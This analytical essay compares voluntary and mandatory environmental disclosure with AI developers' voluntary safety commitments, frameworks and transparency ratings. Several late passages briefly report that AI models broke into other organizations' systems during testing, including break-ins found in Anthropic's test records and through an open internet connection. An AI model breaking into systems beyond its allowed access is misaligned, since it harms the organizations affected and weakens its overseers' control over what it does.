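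Dirty companies often join, which complicates the evidence in another way. They have more cheap improvements left to make, so they may improve faster than clean companies with or without a program. Some of their progress is also due to chance. A plant that has an accidental release one year looks much better the next year if nothing goes wrong. Membership also isn't good evidence that a company is clean. According to Coglianese and Nash, the EPA's inspector general found that some members of Performance Track, the agency's program for environmental leaders, had more violations and toxic releases than the average for their sector.

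When a company joins can matter as much as whether it joins. Climate Challenge was an agreement between the US Department of Energy and electric utilities to limit greenhouse gases. Utilities set their own commitments, faced no penalty for missing them, and could leave at any time. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 utilities that produced 61 percent of US electricity between 1995 and 2000. They classed utilities that enrolled at the official launch in March 1995 as early joiners.

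Early joiners reduced their emissions more than nonparticipants, but late joiners did not, and participants as a whole did not differ significantly from nonparticipants. The early joiners faced more political pressure in their home states and had closer ties to the trade association. Late joiners had invested much less in environmental improvements. By the time they joined, a utility could draw criticism for staying out and avoid it simply by signing. Nine months after the launch, for example, a nonprofit put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly for failing to participate.

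Selection may overstate the program's effect even for early joiners, since they had started making cuts before the program existed and wanted credit for them. But the difference between early and late joiners is a reason not to judge a program by its founding members, because later members may have joined for quite different reasons.

### Which AI companies signed

AI companies have now had several chances to join voluntary programs. The table covers some of the main developers and three sets of commitments, using the original lists of signatories for the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice.

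| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| xAI | No | Signed | Safety chapter only |
| Mistral (France) | No | Signed | Signed |
| Zhipu (China) | No | Signed | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba (China) | No | No | No |

A "no" in the table does not always mean a refusal. The White House dealt almost entirely with American companies, and xAI had only just started up when the first seven companies signed. Meta did refuse to sign the EU code, arguing in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI accepted the code's chapter on safety and security but not the other two, on transparency and copyright. The Act still applies to both companies, because the code is only one way of showing compliance with it.

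Six countries and ten companies signed the latest voluntary program, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on November 9, 2026. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. Signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

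Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox" in which the environmental programs that offer the greatest benefits tend to attract the fewest members, because governments also make them the hardest to enter. The lists of AI signatories fit this pattern only in part. Meta and xAI both accepted the loosely worded Seoul commitments, then declined to sign some or all of the more detailed EU code. But Google signed the code and not the less demanding Paris Call, so companies clearly consider more than the wording of a commitment.

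If model capability is the measure, the companies whose reports matter most have mostly joined the voluntary programs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest models, and all three signed the first three sets of commitments. The main exception is Google's absence from the Paris Call, which is a serious gap if the shared incident alerts turn out to work.

The answer changes if what matters is how carefully a company handles its models. A developer such as DeepSeek or Alibaba that lets anyone download a model's weights cannot take the model back or monitor how people use it. Tests before release are its best chance to catch a dangerous ability, so its test results may matter a great deal even if its models are somewhat weaker than the best. The commitments cover these developers least. But whether a company has signed does not establish how careful it is. Large, well-known and relatively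 dirty firms were the most likely to join Responsible Care, and a famous AI lab may likewise sign because it has more to lose from a scandal. Outsiders also know least about the companies that publish least, so they cannot easily tell which is the worst.

### Why AI commitments are harder to evaluate

Vidovic and Khanna chose to study 33/50, a program that was already two decades old, because its data were so good. Although factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, the Toxics Release Inventory covered companies whether or not they joined the program, and its records began before the program did. The EPA, rather than the companies, had also set the program's target.

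An AI developer that signs nothing may also publish little, so researchers could lack the data to compare signatories with non-signatories. Counting documents does not solve this problem. Seoul signatories may well publish more safety frameworks than other developers, but they promised to publish them, and the count does not measure whether their models are safer.

The usual corrections are also hard to apply to AI companies. Difference in differences requires comparable measurements from before the commitments, but the first safety framework appeared two months after the White House announcement, and companies have kept changing their tests since. Morgenstern and colleagues could match Climate Wise plants with nonparticipants from a Census file in which the participants made up only about 1 percent of the total. There is no such pool of AI companies, and no nonparticipant closely resembles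 OpenAI. Modeling the decision to join requires a factor that affects whether a company signs but not how safe its AI models are. A company's home country is a poor candidate because Chinese and American developers also differ in their laws, customers and access to computer chips.

Even with a perfectly matched comparison group, researchers would still have to work out which commitment to credit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed all four sets while the EU and several American states were writing laws on the same subjects. Researchers studying 33/50 had trouble separating its effects from those of just one other agreement, the Montreal Protocol.

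An outside body could come closest to an independent benchmark by running the same safety tests on every publicly available model, whether or not its developer had signed a voluntary commitment. This would put DeepSeek and Anthropic on the same scale, and repeated tests could show whether signatories were improving faster than other developers. The tests would not cover models that companies use only internally, or accidents during development. For example, testing the finished Claude models would not have revealed the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own test records.

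## What voluntary reports contain and leave out

Companies that join a voluntary program still decide much of what goes into their reports, and outsiders can rarely find out what they omitted. The 1605(b) greenhouse gas registry is an exception, because American electric utilities also had to file detailed fuel records with a federal regulator. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the reductions that utilities reported to the registry with their actual emissions. Participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas nonparticipants' emissions fell.

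Utilities could do this without writing anything false. They could pick individual projects to report and decide where each one began and ended. They could measure a reduction against a past year's emissions or an estimate of what they would otherwise have emitted. They could report lower emissions per unit of electricity instead of a lower total.

Suppose a utility has two power plants, and each emitted 10 million tons of carbon dioxide in the baseline year.

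| | Baseline year (million tons) | Reporting year (million tons) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Plant B | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Whole company | 20 | 23 | +3 |

The utility can report plant A as a project and claim a reduction of 2 million tons without mentioning plant B, though the reduction may come only from generating less electricity at A and more at B. If the company's total output grew from 20 to 25 million megawatt-hours, it can report that its overall emissions per megawatt-hour fell by 8 percent. If it estimates that plant B would have emitted 17 million tons without a more efficient turbine, it can claim another reduction of 2 million tons there. Each claim is true or at least defensible, even though the company emits 3 million tons more than before.

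The fuel records were much harder to shape this way. A company officer had to sign them, an independent accountant had to certify them, and both the officer and the company risked significant penalties. Power plants did not yet capture carbon, so the researchers could calculate a utility's emissions from the fuel it burned. According to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), which describes an early version of the study, 323 of 550 reports came from utilities whose emissions had risen. Lyon said the problem was "not that companies are lying" but that they were taking advantage of lax rules.

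Some participants did the opposite. Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, looked more closely at 54 participating utilities and found many that had understated their reductions. They measured the gap as

*(R − A) / R*

where *R* is the reduction a utility reported and *A* is the one it actually made. The utility in the example reported 2 million tons at plant A while its total rose by 3 million, so its gap is 2.5. One that cut 5 million tons but reported only 2 million would have a gap of −1.5. Growing utilities, which needed regulators' approval to expand, were more likely to exaggerate. Utilities exposed to market competition were more likely to understate, especially when profits were low, perhaps because their investors regarded environmental projects as a waste of money. For anyone trying to use the registry, errors in both directions are hardly better than errors in one.

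The Department of Energy partly tightened the rules in 2006. Under the federal regulations (eCFR), a company that does not seek to register its emissions reductions may still report on only selected parts of its business, gases or sources. The government suspended the program in 2011 because of budget cuts. AI companies have much the same freedom to choose which test results to publish as the utilities had in their reports, and outsiders have no equivalent of the fuel records to check those results against.

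### Errors and thin spots in climate reports

CDP's questionnaire is more standardized than the registry was, but companies make basic mistakes in their answers. *Abominable greenhouse gas bookkeeping casts serious doubts on climate intentions* (Garcia-Vega, Hoepner and colleagues, 2023) checked whether the answers of 33 oil and gas companies added up. Between 2010 and 2019, these companies reported their total direct emissions and, if they wished, broke the total down by region, type of gas or other categories. In 175 of 731 breakdowns, the parts did not add up to the total. In an average year, 38.9 percent of the companies that gave a breakdown had at least one mismatch.

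Royal Dutch Shell had the worst record, with mismatches in 27 of its 29 breakdowns. Some were small. For 2016, it reported a total of 70 million tons, but its regional figures added up to 70.6 million. A spokeswoman told Accounting Today (*Corporate greenhouse gas numbers don't always add up*) that Shell rounds its numbers and that an outside firm audits them. Frank Schiemann, one of the researchers, objected that rounding errors should fall evenly in both directions. The study classed 15 of Shell's 27 mismatches as favoring the company, which is fairly close to an even split. Rounding may explain much of Shell's record, though not necessarily that of other companies.

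The test is also easy to pass, because a company can invent figures that add up. Garcia-Vega and colleagues found no convincing evidence that companies with outside assurance had fewer mismatches, so hiring a reviewer does not guarantee that anyone checks the sums. Assurance may still distinguish some companies from others. *Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?* (2022) examined S&P 500 companies that answered CDP, and found evidence that total emissions rose among those that had adopted carbon management practices but whose figures were unaudited.

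Researchers reviewed reports from 724 S&P 500 companies from 2010 to 2024 and found that the companies later changed 58 percent of their emissions estimates, usually upward, as E&E News reported in *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions*. The companies deserve credit for the corrections, but people who relied on the first figures usually underestimated emissions. Mandatory reports contain errors too, but a regulator can order a company to fix them.

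A report can also be accurate and still omit what readers most need. *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, a study by Bingler, Kraus and Leippold, examined what supporters of the TCFD's recommendations on climate risk published. More than 2,000 companies and associations had endorsed the recommendations by then. The researchers trained a language model, ClimateBERT, on more than 17,000 sentences that people had labeled by topic, then used it to find climate disclosures in the annual reports of over 800 supporters, including reports from before the recommendations came out in 2017.

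By 2020, disclosure had risen by only about 1.9 percentage points. Most of the increase concerned governance and risk management, where a company can describe its committees and procedures. Outside energy and utilities, supporters wrote little about strategy or about metrics and targets, which investors need in order to judge a company's exposure. The researchers suspect that many supporters rearranged information they already published.

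Calling the disclosures "cheap talk" goes somewhat further than a measure of text volume can support, since one precise figure may be as informative as ten pages of prose. The TCFD's own count, which used yes-or-no judgments and included companies that had not endorsed the TCFD, showed a rise of 6 points. But the uneven coverage is harder to dismiss, because the TCFD recommended disclosure in all four categories.

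### Did AI companies keep their White House promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence on all eight White House commitments. Sixteen companies had accepted them, the last being Apple in July 2024. The researchers divided the text into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

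Of the 16 companies scored, OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 scored zero. They averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to market the models.

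A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and a lab might have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Wang and colleagues accept this but note that at least one company published something on each security item. High scores can also mislead. The companies averaged 92 percent on labeling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that made no such models received full marks. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

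The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the first group's business practices better. The gap resembles the one between early and late joiners in the Climate Challenge program, but the signing date may not explain it. The six highest scorers all signed in July and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Inflection, the other July signatory, was not a member and scored 36.7 percent, below the September average. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. But its members are also some of the largest and most closely watched developers, and 16 companies are too few to separate these explanations.

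### What the safety frameworks promise

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed 12 of the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It used 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0 percent, if it did not mention the subject, to 100 percent, and firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider".

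Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. An industry this young could hardly match aviation, so it is more useful to compare these scores with what AI companies have already shown they can do. A framework that took the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

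The frameworks were weakest where a company would have to commit itself in advance. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed. None reached 25 percent for stating, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept. Many described a harm as "severe" or a risk as "acceptable" without defining either word, so a reader could not tell whether a later decision to release a model had broken the framework.

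Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. A careful company with a short framework can therefore score lower than a careless one that promises more. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. The scoring takes judgment, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check whether they scored G42 generously.

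Meta beat Google DeepMind in SaferAI's assessment, by 21 percent to 20, but other ratings put Google DeepMind ahead. AI Lab Watch, a website that follows the labs' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, covers 33 indicators in six areas and also ranks Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch and the Index consider factors such as safety research and model cards, while SaferAI considered only the frameworks, where Meta had written more specific commitments. A regulator could not tell from any of these ratings which of the two companies is safer.

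### Is AI disclosure improving?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, has scored AI developers since 2023 on 100 items about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

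The lower scores in 2025 may partly reflect changes in how companies were scored. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses a revised list of items, several of which are harder to satisfy than before. It also scores some companies for the first time, including the two lowest scorers. But most companies that appeared in both years also lost points, with Amazon down 2, OpenAI down 14, Meta down 29 and Mistral down 37. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed before. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computation and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

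The index covers much more than safety. IBM's 95 reflects its openness about topics like training data, on which most developers publish very little. In Wang and colleagues' study, IBM scored only 53 percent, which was the average. A company can be open about how it made a model without giving much evidence that it keeps its safety promises, and the reverse is presumably possible too.

The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues think large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. If that is right, new management could undo a good record fairly quickly.

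### Missing documents and results that readers cannot repeat

Some companies have not published what they promised. By the time of SaferAI's assessment, six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral, Zhipu and Inflection, had produced no safety framework. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a shorter kind of system card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

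A draft of xAI's framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its hacking ability. In August, xAI published the final framework without those thresholds. xAI was free to change its draft and may have had good technical reasons, but anyone who read only the final version would not have known that the model had exceeded thresholds the company once proposed.

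When companies publish test results, outsiders often cannot reproduce them. Wan and colleagues found that developers usually disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks but give too little detail about their methods. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model that has already seen the questions may answer them from memory, which could inflate its score on a coding test. On a test of harmful knowledge, it could make the model look more dangerous than it is.

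Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this material. Published test questions could help people misuse a model, and they are likely to end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. These reasons justify keeping the questions secret, but not withholding the number of questions, the number of attempts the model got or whether testers had first removed its safeguards. A trusted outsider could check the material that stays secret.

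The frameworks provide little assurance that outside evaluators could speak freely. Stelling and colleagues looked for a commitment to let these evaluators report their findings independently and without suppression, and all 12 companies scored zero. A company may never interfere in practice, but if a system card summarizes an outside test, the reader has to trust the company about both its own results and its choice of which outside results to include.

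### When a company rewrites its own promises

Corporate climate targets show how easily companies can stop reporting on a voluntary promise. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, used CDP data to follow 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets for 2020. Of these, 633 met their target and 88 failed. The other 320 had stopped mentioning the target by 2021 without disclosing the result.

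Some of the 320 companies had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one for a later year. Others seem to have dropped a target they were going to miss. Among the vanished targets that the researchers could check against the company's reported emissions, 63 percent would have failed. Companies that announced targets had received better environmental ratings and more favorable press coverage. Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty, on average, for those that then missed their targets.

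AI companies revise their frameworks far more often than manufacturers revise climate targets. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outside testers examine its safeguards. The August version of its framework says only that the company "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also weakened a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies, saying instead that it "may notify" them. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had also weakened its framework, and that OpenAI had dropped a commitment from the first version of its Preparedness Framework to a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk.

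Such changes are not always retreats, since a company may find that a threshold measures the wrong thing, or may simplify its public document while improving its internal practice. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a change is a retreat unless the company publishes a list of changes with its reasons. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weakening at xAI and Google DeepMind.

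In its February 2026 policy rewrite, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause on its own if it could not meet its safety requirements. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful company paused while less careful competitors carried on. This is a serious argument, and competitors had not made an equally strong promise. But they had not made one when Anthropic published its first policy either, and the promise was valuable mainly because it did not depend on them. Readers may learn more about present risks from Anthropic's new Risk Reports, but they have less to hold the company to later. SaferAI's score of 34 percent is for the May 2025 version of the policy, so it does not reflect these changes.

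OpenAI instead kept its voluntary framework and, in May 2026, added a separate one for legal compliance. The voluntary promises remain visible, but readers now have to work out which document a safeguard comes from to know whether OpenAI could drop it.

Competition can also weaken a framework even if its text doesn't change. According to Stelling and colleagues, several companies measure a new model's risk relative to models competitors have already released. If one developer releases a dangerous model, a second can argue that its own model adds little risk, and a third can then make the same argument by comparing its model with the second's. The overall risk would rise even though each company was following its published policy.

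### Bad news that companies published anyway

Companies' experience with climate targets gives them a reason to keep quiet about failure. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their 2020 target, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The press covered just three of the failures, and all three companies had admitted them in their own reports. Shares in two of these companies, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, fell by about 4 and 6 percent relative to expectations around the time of the coverage, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are not much evidence, but the researchers worry that the public may punish firms that admit failure more than those that hide it.

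The AI companies' incident accounts of 2026 are therefore an exception to the pattern. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, and Anthropic later published a less flattering explanation of its own cases. All three scoring studies predate these disclosures, so the numbers above don't reflect them.

The disclosures also described what models did outside planned demonstrations, which the scored documents mostly leave out. The incident accounts covered actual failures, whereas a framework describes what a company plans to do if its safeguards fail. Other developers could therefore check their own test environments for faults such as the open internet connection.

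The published cases don't measure how often AI systems misbehave. If a company reports six incidents one month and twelve the next, its models may have become worse, its monitoring may have improved, or it may have decided to publish more. Anthropic's account is easier to interpret because the company stated how many test records it had searched, although it found more cases when it searched more of them.

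The companies did not always choose to speak first. OpenAI, for example, delayed speaking about the German wiki. By 2026 it was also becoming less clear which disclosures were voluntary, since some of these incidents may have fallen under new reporting duties in California or the EU.

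## What compulsory environmental reporting adds

A legal duty can stop companies from reporting selectively, as utilities did in the 1605(b) registry, where they could report a plant that improved and leave out one that got worse. It does not ensure that the figures are correct. Sites covered by the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) must report on each of the 832 listed chemicals and chemical groups that they handle in large enough amounts, but they may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, under what Inside Climate News called "a kind of honor system".

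### Checking the reports against the air

Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) with readings from EPA pollution monitors. The plants reported large drops, but the monitors did not always show similar ones. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from sites too small to report, so the trends could differ somewhat even if the plants reported accurately.

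The second test used only the digits. In many large sets of numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones, a pattern known as Benford's law:

*P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)*

Here *P(d)* is the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d*. About 30 percent should begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. Figures that people invent or round heavily often don't fit. Where first digits in the monitor readings became steadily rarer from 1 to 9, Marchi and Hamilton expected the reported releases to show the same pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, so Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not accurately estimating their releases of these two heavily regulated chemicals. The test cannot distinguish dishonesty from carelessness, because many plants using the same crude assumption could also distort the digits.

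Poor self-reported data can improve. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied Benford's law to lead reports around a change in regulation. They found that the reports had become more accurate, which they called a puzzle.

More direct evidence came in 2023 from temporary air monitors that the EPA had required 20 industrial sites to install around their perimeters. Actual emissions were higher than the company's estimates in virtually every case, according to results compiled by ProPublica and published in Planet Detroit (2025). Levels of a potent carcinogen were more than 30 times higher than estimated at a steel industry plant near Pittsburgh, and levels of another toxic chemical were 156 times higher at a chemical plant in Louisiana. The EPA may have picked sites it already suspected, so these figures are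 a poor guide to the average plant. But they show that estimates can still be far too low after more than three decades of compulsory reporting. A later federal rule required some chemical plants to take corrective action when monitors found too much pollution, but President Trump has given many of them two more years to comply, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Communities Face Broken Promises on Air Pollution Monitoring* (2026).

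Other countries have similar trouble. *The Australian National Pollutant Inventory Fails to Fulfil Its Legislated Goals* (Cooper, Green and Meissner, 2017) found inaccurate estimates for Australia's largest industrial source of airborne lead. More than 50 countries and regions now have registers of this kind. *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers as a Cornerstone of Global Chemicals Management* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists errors in self-reporting and limited enforcement capacity among the registers' common weaknesses.

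### Reductions that happen on paper

Sites often estimate how much of a chemical they release by multiplying the amount they use by the share they assume escapes. Suppose a factory uses 500,000 pounds of solvent a year and assumes that 4 percent evaporates, so it reports 20,000 pounds. The next year it uses the same amount in the same machines, but its engineers now think 3 percent is a better assumption, so it reports 15,000 pounds. The register shows a 25 percent reduction even though the factory's actual emissions have not changed.

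The new estimate may well be the better one, which makes the change hard to criticize. The fair solution is to recalculate the earlier year with the new assumption. Sites must give the TRI a code for the basis of each estimate, as Peng and colleagues note. The code should help readers notice a switch from calculation to measurement, but perhaps not a change in assumptions. An AI company creates the same problem when it changes its safety tests between models and then reports that the risk has gone down.

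Thresholds can produce another kind of false reduction. A site has to report arsenic if it produces or processes more than 25,000 pounds a year. If it processes 26,000 pounds one year and 24,000 the next, its releases may disappear from the register even though they have barely changed.

The TRI allows less secrecy than voluntary safety reporting does. A company may claim only a chemical's identity as a trade secret. The EPA still receives the full report, and the public version replaces the chemical's name with a generic one. A company that redacts a voluntary safety report does not have to show the full version to anyone.

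### How the EPA checks greenhouse gas reports

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which took effect in 2010, leaves sites less freedom over methods. For most kinds of source, a site must report if its yearly emissions have at least the same warming effect as 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide. The program sets four levels of measurement for fuel burning, and larger units must use the higher ones. At the lowest level, a site multiplies the mass of fuel it burned by a standard factor. At the highest, it measures carbon dioxide continuously with equipment that has a fixed cost of $25,000 to $75,000.

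*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) describes how the EPA checks the data that sites report. The reporting software warns sites about possible errors as they enter their data. After a site submits its report, the EPA runs more electronic checks and can question the site about anything irregular. No outside auditor has to approve the figures. The law allows penalties of up to $37,500 a day for failing to report, failing to keep adequate records or falsifying a report, but as of January 2023 the EPA had never taken enforcement action over the program.

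Such checks are probably good at catching a misplaced decimal point and less good at catching a figure that is plausible but consistently too low. Even so, they produced a very large set of comparable data. For 2023, according to EPA's *GHGRP Reported Data*, 7,544 facilities reported direct emissions totaling 2.58 billion metric tons. (The agency announced in September 2025 that it would seek to end the program, as EDGI's *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026) recounts.)

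The EU goes further in its emissions trading system. Industrial sites need an allowance for each ton they emit, so they could save money by underreporting. The rules specify how to calculate emissions, accredited outside verifiers check the results, and an independent reviewer then confirms them.

### Did companies pollute less once they had to report?

The American program is an unusually good test of the effect of publication, because sites began measuring their emissions in 2010 but the EPA did not publish any figures until January 2012. Tomar compared emissions from 2010 to 2013 at American sites and at Canadian ones, which had been reporting publicly since 2004. After publication, emissions from the American sites fell by 7.9 percent relative to the Canadian ones, though the estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 2 to 14 percent.

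Moving production abroad is unlikely to explain the cuts, because they were concentrated in industries such as cement, where production is hard to move. Lower production is also unlikely to be the main cause, because emissions per unit of output fell by about 7 percent, although this result was no longer statistically significant once Tomar added the full set of control variables. Two years can be long enough for factories to reduce emissions. One American arsenal fitted new boiler controls in three days and cut the boiler's carbon dioxide emissions by 4 percent.

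Tomar's main explanation is that managers compared their own sites with their rivals'. A cement maker usually knows roughly how much cement a local competitor produces. Suppose each makes a million tons a year, and the new data show that the competitor emits 800,000 tons of carbon dioxide while the manager's own site emits 900,000. The manager now knows that it is possible to make the same amount of cement with lower emissions, and that outsiders can make the same comparison.

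Several results support this explanation. The spread of emissions within industries narrowed by 20 to 31 percent. Sites that looked bad next to their peers later made larger cuts, but this relationship appeared only when Tomar ranked sites using figures that were already public at the time, not newer figures that managers could not yet have seen. This suggests the cuts were not just due to chance, where unusually bad results tend to improve by themselves.

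Reporting privately to the EPA had no measurable effect. Tomar had to estimate the sites' emissions for 2008 and 2009, before the program began, so a small effect could have gone undetected. The result matters for AI because some proposals, including the one by Kolt and colleagues, would send certain safety information only to governments. An AI regulator could still act on confidential reports, whereas the EPA was mostly collecting data for possible future rules. If a regulator does nothing with the reports, this result gives little reason to expect them to change a company's behavior.

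The British evidence supports the same conclusion, although the law was quite different. Since 2013, UK-incorporated companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The board must approve the report, the company's auditor reviews it, and directors who are reckless about compliance can be fined. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies elsewhere in western Europe between 2009 and 2018. It measured emissions using verified records from the EU emissions trading system, which used the same methods before and after the British law.

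The British companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. Their emissions relative to sales fell by 10 percent. Companies with many sites, in several industries or countries, tended to cut less. Downar and colleagues left out sites that shut down, as well as power plants, because the UK had introduced an extra carbon charge on power plants in the same year. They could not rule out that some companies had moved emissions outside Europe. Since every company covered by the law was British, any other change that affected only British industry could have contributed to the result.

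In *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, Jouvenot and Krueger (2019) estimate the same law's effect at about 16 percent. They relied on companies' voluntary answers to CDP and on estimates by private data firms. The smaller figure deserves more confidence because it comes from verified records.

The TRI's own effect on pollution is harder to establish because there were no comparable figures before it existed, and afterwards every large site in the covered industries had to report. *Which Type of Sunlight is the Best Disinfectant?* (Matisoff, 2011) reviews earlier studies and reports that they disagree. Some found that companies with large releases lost stock market value and then reduced their emissions. Others found that the information made no difference, or traced the reductions to other regulations.

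### Why the state rules made no difference

Matisoff's study is the main evidence against compulsory reporting. By 2007, Wisconsin, New Jersey, Connecticut, West Virginia and Maine required large emitters to report greenhouse gases. Using fuel records from 1994 to 2007, Matisoff matched power plants in these states with similar plants elsewhere, and separately matched plants whose owners answered CDP's voluntary questionnaire with plants whose owners did not.

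The state rules had no detectable effect on plants' total emissions or on their carbon intensity (emissions per unit of electricity generated). Plants whose owners answered CDP's questionnaire reduced their carbon intensity by about 0.4 percent a year, but their total emissions did not fall significantly. *Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?* similarly linked basic openness with better carbon efficiency, on one measure.

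These results don't show that voluntary reporting works better. The owners chose to answer CDP, and Matisoff accepts that a new interest in carbon management could explain both that choice and the improvement. A power plant in Wisconsin had to report, so selection effects are less likely to explain the finding for the state rules.

The national program and the British law differed from the state rules in several ways that could explain their better results. State data, for example, were often hard to find. Matisoff describes a "hodgepodge" of requirements, with figures that readers sometimes had to request from state energy offices and that might be incomplete or out of date. Wisconsin was an exception because it put its data online. The EPA, by contrast, published all its greenhouse gas figures together, as an interactive map and as spreadsheets.

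The national program also had wider coverage than state programs such as Maine's. In its first year, it covered more than 6,200 sites, which together produced about half of all US emissions. A plant manager in Maine could not use the state's reports to compare the plant with competitors in states that had no reporting rule.

The state rules may also have given readers little new information, since anyone with a power plant's federal fuel records could already calculate its emissions, as Matisoff did. But a new reporting duty can have an effect even after earlier disclosure. Emissions figures for individual British sites were already public before 2013, and more than two thirds of the British companies in Downar and colleagues' study had answered CDP, yet the new law still seems to have had an effect. Perhaps this was because readers no longer had to work out who owned each site and add up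 the figures. Downar and colleagues cite a similar result for American mines, which became safer after their owners had to include accident records in annual reports, although a government agency already held the same records.

Some of the difference may come from the industries studied rather than the design of the laws. Matisoff studied only power plants, which Tomar excluded, as did Downar and colleagues. Like the manufacturers in Climate Wise, power plant owners already had a reason to save fuel, and a regulated utility can often pass its costs on to customers. Nobody has shown that the state rules would also have failed in other industries, such as cement.

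| Duty | Who could see the figures | What was new to readers | Effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US program, 2010–2011 | Only the EPA | Nothing yet | None detected |
| US program, from 2012 | Anyone, in one national database | Most sites' emissions | Down 7.9% |
| UK company law, from 2013 | Anyone, in annual reports | Company totals | Down about 8% |
| US state rules, to 2007 | Often only people who asked the state | Little, for power plants | None detected |

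### What the effective duties had in common

Both of the duties that worked made figures public in a common unit and covered a company's main competitors too. The figures also reached people who had a reason to use them, though these were not always investors. When the EPA proposed its program, it received 766 letters about the rules for ordinary fuel burning. Most came from manufacturers who objected to the burden, seven came from environmental advocates, and none came from investors. Tomar likewise found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. Companies cut emissions more in states whose senators favored action on climate change, which suggests that they were thinking about future laws. Investors may have mattered more in Britain, where the figures appear in a document written for shareholders.

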